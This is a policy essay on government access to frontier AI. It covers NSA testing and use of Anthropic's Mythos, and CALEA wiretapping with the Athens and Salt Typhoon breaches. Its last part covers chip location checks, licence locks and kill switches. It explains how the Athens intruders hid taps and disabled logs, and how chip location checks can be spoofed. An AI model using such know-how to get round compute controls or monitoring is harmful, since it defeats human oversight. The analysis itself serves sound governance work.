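The security services were involved in Britain's AI Safety Institute from the start. The government taskforce that preceded it, set up in 2023, had the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) to work on criminal misuse, and cooperation with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

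The AI Security Institute still belongs to the science ministry, but it does pass on its access to AI models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is the clearest public case of a civilian testing body supplying a frontier model to a security agency.

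### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 American spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should test models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which cites a Washington Post report on the dispute, suggests the administration preferred the spy agencies. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Representative Himes told a panel that denying intelligence agencies early access would be "insane", as reported in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

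President Trump settled the matter on 2 June, mostly in the NSA's favour. The part of the White House order on frontier models works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.
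3. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together.
4. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It lists the Commerce Department, through NIST, among the bodies to consult on the arrangements as a whole, but not among those the NSA director must consult about covered models. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen wouldn't qualify as covered. CAISI therefore keeps the testing for other risks, more or less by default.

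A company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. The order lets officials decide when to share their assessments with developers, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The label has few consequences for now, but an official who later wanted to restrict dangerous models would already have a list of them.

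The public may also have to wait longer than 30 days. That period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the company may decide, or feel obliged, to delay the public release until those partners have fixed their software.

The clause on licensing only prevents one section of the order from being read as permission for a licensing system. That is weaker than the explicit prohibition Defense One describes, and the order elsewhere preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Later that month, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

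### The unpublished framework

A company deciding whether to hand over a model mainly needs to know what the NSA may do with it during those 30 days. Testing would show the agency how dangerous the model is, but if the agency may also use the model, it could spend a month looking for flaws in foreign networks before the model's other users start fixing them. The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to a framework that the agencies had 60 days to design with developers.

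The administration met its deadline for the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House planned that only participating companies would see the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

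There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they score well without being better or safer in general. A published hacking benchmark would also show foreign governments what American officials consider difficult. But neither reason justifies keeping the rules on who may use a model and for what secret, and those rules would show whether testing can turn into spying.

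In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, one detail that did become public. The exclusion spares the developers who would lose the most from early notice, but it is a strange gap for safety.

### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on using AI for national security. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also calls for them to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on a single company.

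The NSA is therefore both an examiner of AI models under the order and a customer for them under the memorandum. If its examiners find that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, their colleagues at the agency would want it. Banks that lend to the companies they rate have a similar conflict of interest, and usually have to keep their lending and rating departments separate. The published parts of the order and memorandum don't show whether the NSA has to do the same.

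The memorandum also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing, information-sharing and technical support. A company that accepted the help would probably have to explain where its models run and who can copy the weights, which are among the most valuable facts that compute reports would have revealed. But the company would be sharing them voluntarily and could benefit from doing so.

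The NSA can use many models as a customer, without special access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went on public sale in July 2026 and reached federal customers in August through an approved service.

### How the NSA got Mythos

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA still got it, while the Pentagon, its parent department, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and trying to stop working with the company.

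The reports trace this access to Anthropic's own preview programme, Project Glasswing. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA was reportedly one of the programme's original 40 organisations. One of Axios's sources likewise said the agency was among the members Anthropic hadn't named. CAISI may also have tested the model, but these reports don't say that CAISI supplied it.

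An ordinary Pentagon contract doesn't explain the access either. Talks over the contract had broken down because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. Defense One reports that the NSA got "carveouts" with the company, so there was some separate agreement, but its terms aren't public. The two uses Anthropic had refused did not include hacking foreign networks.

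The agency's use of the model seems to have widened quickly. It started with its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and by early June was exploring offensive operations, according to a Financial Times report that TechRepublic summarises. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions attacks on China and Iran in its headline, but the article says only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) describes any role in offensive missions as unconfirmed, and the arrangement as legally unclear because of the supply-chain designation.

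The New York Times gave a more specific account in August, which Defense One relays. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) supports the account of defensive use, citing a US official who said on the record that the model had found such flaws during an authorised test.

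The reports support the claim that the NSA tested Mythos for use against Chinese networks, but they don't establish that it broke into any with the model's help. Nearly all of the information comes from anonymous officials, and if the NSA had succeeded, it would have good reason to call the work experimental.

The Mythos case looks a lot like commandeering, since access that most organisations used for defence became a possible means of attack within about two months. But the access came from a company, which also sent engineers to help. A law against sharing CAISI's test results would not have affected that access. The NSA also didn't gain control of the model. When the government restricted Mythos 5 in June, parts of the agency lost access along with other users.

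### Testing and "potential nationalization"

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would combine testing and takeover planning in one law. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

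The same programme would have to draw up options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) seemed likely to arise. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft of a broad federal AI law also combines evaluation with planning for potential nationalization.

These bills fit the objection better than anything CAISI has done. The weights matter most, because a government with the weights and enough chips could run the model without the company's cooperation. The programme would also have a plan and trained testers. It would still lack the legal authority to take over a company, which Congress would have to grant or the president would have to find in an older statute. The choice of department also matters, because the Energy Department, though civilian, designs and maintains America's nuclear weapons.

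A government facing superintelligence with no plan would improvise one, as Hawley and Blumenthal could point out, but the office that writes the plan doesn't need to be the one that tests AI systems. A company would have more reason to be candid with testers who weren't also working out how to nationalise it.

### Was civilian testing the way in?

On one reading of this history, security agencies gained access to the labs through civilian testers. Companies that had never shown an unreleased model to anyone in government got used to showing them to a small, friendly institute of scientists. The institute invited the NSA to join its task force, then agreed to classified testing. When the White House asked for 30 days of access in 2026, the leading labs had already been giving the government access for nearly two years.

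On the other reading, the agencies stepped in because CAISI was too weak to do the job. There is plenty of evidence that it was weak. Fortune (2025) reported fears of deep cuts at the institute within weeks of Trump's return. In April 2026 CAISI's new director, who had come from Anthropic, lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

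Companies noticed which officials had influence. The Commerce Department had made CAISI industry's primary contact on testing commercial AI. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models, it dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

For the United States, the second reading fits better. The NSA had its own testing centre before the civilian institute opened, it got Mythos from Anthropic, and the president gave it a new programme instead of CAISI's old one. An agency that could easily take over the civilian channel would have had less need for any of this. The first reading still explains part of what happened, since CAISI probably made early access seem normal. It would explain more if NSA staff learned on the TRAINS task force how to test frontier models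 and then used that experience to write the classified benchmark, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

The administration appears to have helped create this gap, however. Before it gave the NSA the lead, it had dismissed CAISI's director and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. A bigger budget would not have kept the agencies out either. Britain's institute has the money and the staff, and British intelligence still got Mythos through it. A strong civilian tester seems to affect how a security agency gets access to a model more than how likely it is to get it, though this conclusion rests on only two countries.

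A larger role for security agencies can still change who else learns what the testers find. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and any company considering the model could read it. In late June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and keep publishing where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's expertise but argues that open findings help outside researchers and companies. By November CAISI still wasn't publishing its research.

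By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass AI companies, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention. A rule against sharing data with spies wouldn't prevent this kind of capture.

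A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for a president to abolish or defund the centre. Congress would probably also have to require the centre to publish its findings to keep them public.

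## What happened when telephone networks were built for wiretapping?

A government learns about AI models through testing and reporting, but these don't give it a permanent way into a company's machines. American telephone companies have had to provide one since the 1990s, and foreign spies have found it.

### What the law requires

In the early 1990s, American police feared that digital telephone networks would soon make wiretapping impossible. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which required telephone companies, or carriers, to make sure police could carry out legally authorized wiretaps on their networks. The act gave police no new right to listen to calls.

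Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier must be able to do four things:

1. isolate one customer's calls and messages so that the government can intercept them as they happen, without picking up anyone else's
2. isolate the records that identify each call, such as the number dialled
3. deliver both to a place the government chooses, away from the carrier's premises
4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of everyone else's communications

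Each interception needs a court order "or other lawful authorization". That phrase covers more than ordinary police warrants. The act mentions emergency taps under FISA, the law on spying inside the United States, so Congress expected intelligence agencies to use these systems too.

The U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements* and the provisions that follow it require the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's employees to activate a tap on its switching premises, so the police can't start one there from their own headquarters. Carriers also had to build in spare capacity, because the attorney general published how many simultaneous taps they should be ready for and a maximum they should be able to reach quickly.

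Congress included some limits in the act. Officials may not dictate the design of a network or forbid a new feature. Industry bodies can write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows them complies with the law. If customers encrypt their own messages, the carrier doesn't have to decrypt them. The act also exempted "information services", which covered much of what people then did online. According to the FCC (1999), Congress wanted to preserve only "a narrowly focused capability" for the police while protecting privacy and new technology.

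The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the civilian regulator of telephones and broadcasting, writes the rules that implement CALEA. In 2005 it extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Congress hadn't amended the act, so the commission relied on a clause that lets it treat a provider as a carrier if its service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2006.

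The commission had a good argument, because Congress had written that clause for new technology, and a wiretapping law that covered only old telephones would soon have been useless. The extension didn't change who could order a tap. But in 2005 the commission, a civilian regulator, removed much of the exemption's protection for internet providers that had relied on it in 1994.

### Did built-in access lead to more wiretaps?

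If governments do more of something when it gets easier, CALEA should have led to more wiretaps. Judges have reported their wiretap orders since the late 1960s. The counts below come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Court-authorized orders for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* for up to 1994, U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519* for 2004 and 2013, and its *Wiretap Report 2025* for the latest year.

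| Year | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 121 | 607 | 728 |
| 1984 | 289 | 512 | 801 |
| 1994 | 554 | 600 | 1,154 |
| 2004 | 730 | 980 | 1,710 |
| 2013 | 1,476 | 2,100 | 3,576 |
| 2025 | 873 | 862 | 1,735 |

The annual number of authorized wiretaps rose by 44% in the decade before CALEA and by 48% in the decade after it, so the growth rate barely changed. The number then more than doubled by 2013 and reached 4,148 in 2015. It has since fallen by 58%, although carriers must still provide wiretap access.

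These numbers can't isolate CALEA's effect. Its main requirements took effect only in 1998, and carriers could ask for extensions, so no single year marks the change. Mobile phones also changed how criminals communicated. Judges authorized 410 taps on people's homes in 1993 but only eight in 2013, when 97% of taps were on portable devices. Drug policy matters even more. Narcotics was the main offence in 87% of wiretaps in 2013 and 51% in 2025. The Drug Enforcement Administration's total fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, which the agency attributed to having cleared a backlog of old cases.

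Congress meant CALEA to prevent a decline in wiretapping. If digital networks were going to make calls too hard for the police to tap, the number of wiretaps might have fallen sharply without the act. In that case, the act had a large effect even if the number stayed the same.

Costs fit the theory a little better. *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 2519*, the U.S. Courts' table for the decade to 2003, puts the average cost of a wiretap in 1993 at $57,256. By 2013 the average had fallen to $41,119, even before adjusting for inflation, and the courts were authorizing nearly four times as many wiretaps. By 2025 the average had risen to $92,963 and the number of wiretaps had fallen. But these figures are not enough to show that lower costs caused the increase, because costs and wiretaps both rose between 1993 and 2003, and the 2025 average covers fewer than half of that year's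 orders.

Encryption may explain some of the decline since 2015. In 2025 officials encountered encrypted messages in 525 wiretaps and could not read them in 486, which is 28% of all the wiretaps authorized. CALEA gives them little help because of its limit on decryption.

The counts have two other weaknesses. Prosecutors often report late to protect ongoing investigations, so the count for 2010 rose from an initial 3,194 to 4,178 by 2014. The counts also leave out surveillance under FISA, so an intelligence agency could use carriers' wiretap systems far more than before without changing the numbers in the table. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes separate figures for FISA surveillance in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

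Judging by court figures, police use of built-in access has stayed fairly small. The average tap installed in 2013 caught the conversations of 97 people, or about 226,000 people across all taps that year, with some counted more than once. That is a lot of people, and most of them weren't suspects, but it isn't mass surveillance.

### Athens, 2004–2005

People other than the police can use a tap built into a telephone network. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis drew on parliamentary depositions and technical documents to reconstruct how intruders used Vodafone Greece's own equipment to spy on the Greek government.

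The Swedish company Ericsson made Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls. Ericsson's wiretapping system included software in the switch that could copy a conversation and send the copy to the police. It also had a separate management program where the carrier's staff entered each warrant. Comparing that program's list with the taps running on the switch could reveal any tap without a warrant. In early 2003, a routine upgrade gave Vodafone the copying software, but Vodafone hadn't bought the management program.

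The intruders then worked as follows:

1. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, they installed their own software in three telephone exchanges. They altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch, and did it without having to restart anything.
2. Their software gave orders directly to Ericsson's copying software, so nobody had to enter a warrant.
3. When a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch sent a second copy of the conversation to one of 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered. Text messages told them where the caller was.
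4. They kept the list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory, and changed the command that lists running programs so that it left theirs out.
5. When they wanted to give new instructions, they typed a harmless command followed by six spaces. This turned off the switch's log, along with the alarm that should have sounded when the log stopped.

The intruders tapped about 100 phones. The victims included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody knows how many calls they recorded.

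In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the rogue code. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed at once, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. Vodafone kept the switches' transaction logs for only five days and wiped other access records in a later upgrade. By 2007 investigators still hadn't identified the intruders, though they had many theories, including that a Vodafone insider or an American spy agency was involved. The Greek privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

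The built-in function saved the intruders a great deal of work, but they still needed rare expertise and the equivalent of 6,500 lines of code. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the case as evidence that interception interfaces become inviting targets, though Bellovin put more stress on logging and procedure. The Athens case supports both points, since Vodafone had the interception software but not the software that records who uses it. Greece's decree on how to carry out lawful interceptions took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after the order to remove the rogue code.

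### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, press reports revealed that Chinese state hackers, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American carriers. That November, the FBI and CISA (2024) said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that courts had ordered carriers to give the police.

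Estimates of the damage kept growing. *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (Nextgov, 2024) reported that about 80 providers in the United States and abroad were affected, along with some 150 high-value targets. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) counts at least nine major American providers and reports that the hackers targeted politicians' phones, including that of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. By August 2026 the total had reached hundreds of companies, according to *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026).

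People disagree about how far CALEA was to blame. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, reported in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) that the hackers were widely believed to have exploited the access the act requires. A senior FBI official, however, told Nextgov that the hackers did reach the wiretap systems, but that these were one target among several and not always how they got in. In two of the networks, the official said, the hackers had been exploring elsewhere before they moved to the CALEA system.

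The official's more specific account suggests that the hackers could have stolen most of the call records without CALEA. The wiretap systems could also have shown them whom American authorities were watching. Carriers use the same systems for FISA orders against foreign agents, so a hacker who saw the active orders could tell Beijing which of its spies the FBI had found. The official wouldn't say which FISA-governed systems the hackers had reached.

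The FCC responded in January 2025, five days before the change of administration, by ruling that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone, including foreign hackers. It expected basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The commission also proposed rules that would have required carriers and broadcasters to write cybersecurity plans. EPIC (2025) recounts that privacy groups and the R Street Institute supported the ruling. The carriers' trade associations asked the commission to withdraw it.

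The commission reversed itself on 20 November 2025 and also dropped the proposed rules. The FCC's order, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), argues that the relevant provision covers only live interceptions on a carrier's switching premises. It also criticises the previous commission for not consulting the public, and cites carriers' voluntary promises to fix flaws faster, control access better and share more information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, writing, "Handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers".

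The majority had a respectable legal case, because the act does mention switching premises. But the result is lopsided, because CALEA, as the commission now reads it, requires carriers to keep the wiretap access but not to secure the rest of the network, which hackers have already used to reach that access. Other laws impose some security duties on carriers, though Gomez pointed out that those duties hadn't addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used.

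A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 had already warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing the report would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. That's uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had used one of the weaknesses it described for scouting but not to break in.

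### Three risks that differ for AI

Congress intended CALEA's wiretap access for the state from the start, so the law isn't an example of a civilian system being commandeered. AI reporting has a civilian purpose, and a company that emails a form to a regulator doesn't give anyone access to its network. The closest AI equivalents to CALEA are testers' access to unreleased models and the controls that some people want to build into chips. The telephone cases still help to separate three risks that critics of AI oversight often treat as one.

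One risk is use beyond the original purpose. There is little public information about whether this happened under CALEA, because the court figures cover only taps that judges authorized and reported. This risk is the main worry about AI reports, especially detailed incident reports.

Officials can legally expand a law's reach without misusing it. The FCC extended CALEA openly, after public consultation, and won in court. AI rules can allow similar expansion. The EU's AI Office can extend duties to smaller models by designating them, and the 2024 draft rule on compute reports would have let officials add topics. A company that considers only its duties on the day a law passes may therefore underestimate what it will later have to do.

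The telephone evidence is strongest for the risk of theft by outsiders, and rules about which agency may see the data do little to prevent it. Hackers can also steal from the government directly. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, hackers broke into a network that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps through an internet provider's equipment. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) calls the hackers China-linked, though the Justice Department did not name anyone in its notice to Congress. According to Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026), the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China had most likely used an AI tool to enter sensitive networks used by the FBI and the CIA.

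A small AI regulator is unlikely to guard its files better than the FBI does. However, a thief would get less from those files than from a wiretap system. A stolen compute report might help someone plan a burglary, but it wouldn't let them copy the weights or stop a training run.

### Warrants and logs

Defenders of built-in access argue that the state will listen in anyway, and that an official system at least comes with warrants and records. History supports this argument. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, with no warrants and no published count. Under CALEA, a wiretap needs legal authorization, and a carrier's employee has to turn it on. Judges must report their wiretap orders, so the public knows that police wiretaps have become rarer since 2015.

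The same argument favours a published law on AI testing over the arrangements of 2026, when the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos Preview on terms that neither side has made public. The argument is weaker as a defence of ordinary AI reporting. Congress expected the state to use CALEA, so it had to settle who could order a tap and on what authority. The people who design a safety report may never consider what a spy agency should have to prove before reading it.

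An official system doesn't end informal ones, either. After September 2001, when CALEA was seven years old, the NSA collected some Americans' international calls and emails without court orders, and telephone companies helped. But surveillance law specified what authorization the companies should have asked for, so customers could sue them, and the lawsuits continued until Congress granted the companies immunity in 2008. An AI company that quietly lets the NSA use an unreleased model breaks no comparable law.

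## Could chip location checks become an off switch?

Compute reports, registries, incident channels and lab access all leave the company in charge of its own machines. A chip that ran only with official permission would give the government technical control over them. Several parts of such a chip already exist because engineers have been working on ways to catch chip smugglers.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get some to China, and inspectors are easy to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and set up dummy servers with serial-number stickers in their place. A signal from the chip itself would be harder to fake than a sticker.

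### How a delay sets a distance

The most promising method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.

The chip can't be farther away than this:

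maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took about 5 milliseconds each way. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km per millisecond, which puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

The vacuum figure is safer because no signal can travel faster, but it also makes it harder to confirm the location of chips that are where their owners say they are. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul. To rule out Qingdao at the vacuum speed, a landmark in Seoul would need to receive the chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, and a slow connection could make even a chip in Seoul miss that limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates from real delays that such failures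 might occur more than half the time.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Using more landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because each one places the chip within a circle and the chip must be where the circles overlap. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks.

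The chip also needs time to compute its answer. Counting this as travel time makes the distance limit looser but still valid. If the landmark subtracts an allowance for computing, a cheat who computes faster than allowed for can hide about 100 km of fibre for every millisecond saved.

Relaying the signal through another computer doesn't make a distant chip appear closer, because the detour adds delay. But if a landmark's distance estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds, someone with a private fibre line can make the chip appear closer than it is, because the line avoids the usual congestion and indirect routes.

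Stolen keys are a more serious problem, because a cheap computer near the landmark could then answer for a chip in another country. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its key storage to withstand advanced physical attacks. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their test distinguished 24 Nvidia H200 chips with 98.8% accuracy, or 100% when they ran it twice. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a cheat who made it 1% faster could hide about 2,900 km of fibre between the chip and the landmark. They acknowledge that the method isn't ready for use.

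Despite these flaws, delay checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. A smuggler would have to beat the check continually, which is harder than fooling one inspector. But the check can't detect chips sitting in a warehouse, because it only works on chips that are switched on and connected.

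### Four functions that people confuse

Arguments about "chip tracking" often run together four functions that need different equipment and give outsiders different amounts of power.

| Function | Hardware | Firmware | Keys and outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Existing chips | An update that answers challenges | A secret key in each chip; landmark servers |
| Reporting use | Existing chips if the owner is honest; otherwise separate sensors or network taps | Logs of power use and workload | A key to sign the logs |
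| Refusing to run without a renewed licence | A secure clock or counter; probably new, tamper-resistant chips | Stops or slows work when the licence expires | A secret key that signs licences, held by the issuer |
| Remote shutdown | A connection the owner can't easily cut | Obeys a signed order to stop | A secret key that signs orders, held by whoever may give them |

It is hard to get reliable reports of how chips are used, because owners can lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using external sensors to measure how much power the chips draw. If the chips draw far more power than the declared work needs, the owner may be secretly training a model.

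A licence gives stronger control than a remote shutdown. An owner can block a shutdown order, for example by unplugging a network cable. With a licence, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so unplugging the cable would cause it to stop.

A series of firmware updates could turn a chip's location reporting into an off switch. The first update would install a program that regularly answered outside servers. A second could slow the chip down if it went 30 days without passing a check. A third could replace the check with a permit signed by an official, and a fourth could add a command to stop immediately. None of these steps would be a major technical leap once the chip could receive messages securely and prove its identity.

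The people designing location checks have also considered using them to disable chips. IAPS lists "region locking", which printer makers already use on ink cartridges, as one response to a chip whose location a regulator can't verify. The unsigned plan mentions slowing down or deactivating chips after failed checks, but only after thorough testing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes acting on a chip's location among the purposes of location checks.

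Owners could refuse to install the updates or try to reinstall older firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so a reliable lock might need new chips. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would add a secure, tamper-protected processor that enforces rules on the chip's work. If that processor were strong enough, regulators would hardly need to know where the chip was, because they could govern its use remotely.

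A firmware-only lock would therefore work best on the companies least likely to break the law. A smuggler would attack it, but an American cloud company with shareholders and government contracts would probably install the update and leave it alone, so the lock might still be usable to control American labs even if it couldn't stop smuggling. IAPS makes a similar distinction, suggesting that basic security is enough for domestic regulation while catching smugglers takes much more.

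### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version for the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the commerce secretary a year after the law's passage to require a way to verify that exported chips hadn't gone to forbidden countries. An electronic location check would count, as would site inspections or a trusted company's written assurance.

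The secretary could keep a registry of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the details. None of the bill's requirements would apply to chips in the United States, so the bill would give a security agency almost no new information about an American lab's domestic data centres.

The bill's supporters also point to its clause on kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety lobbying group, says the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That overstates the clause in Huizenga's version, which begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and then lists measures that include requiring a kill switch or a location lock. The clause keeps the bill from being read as an order to require a kill switch, but doesn't forbid the secretary to require one.

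The difference could matter two years after the bill became law, when the secretary would start yearly reviews of possible improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The secretary could then require any improvements considered appropriate for exported chips. A licence lock would be one way to prevent unauthorized use. A court might decide that Congress clearly didn't want one, but replacing "direct" with "direct or allow" would leave much less room for argument.

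The requirement would cost the government little, so a shortage of money is unlikely to keep it small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), Senate leaders were preparing to add it to the defence bill along with two other chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills. The Chip Security Act is presumably still one of them. Congress hadn't passed the package by 5 December, and the wording of the kill-switch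 clause could still change.

### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has to reassure two governments with opposite fears. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* recounts. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown technology was ready.

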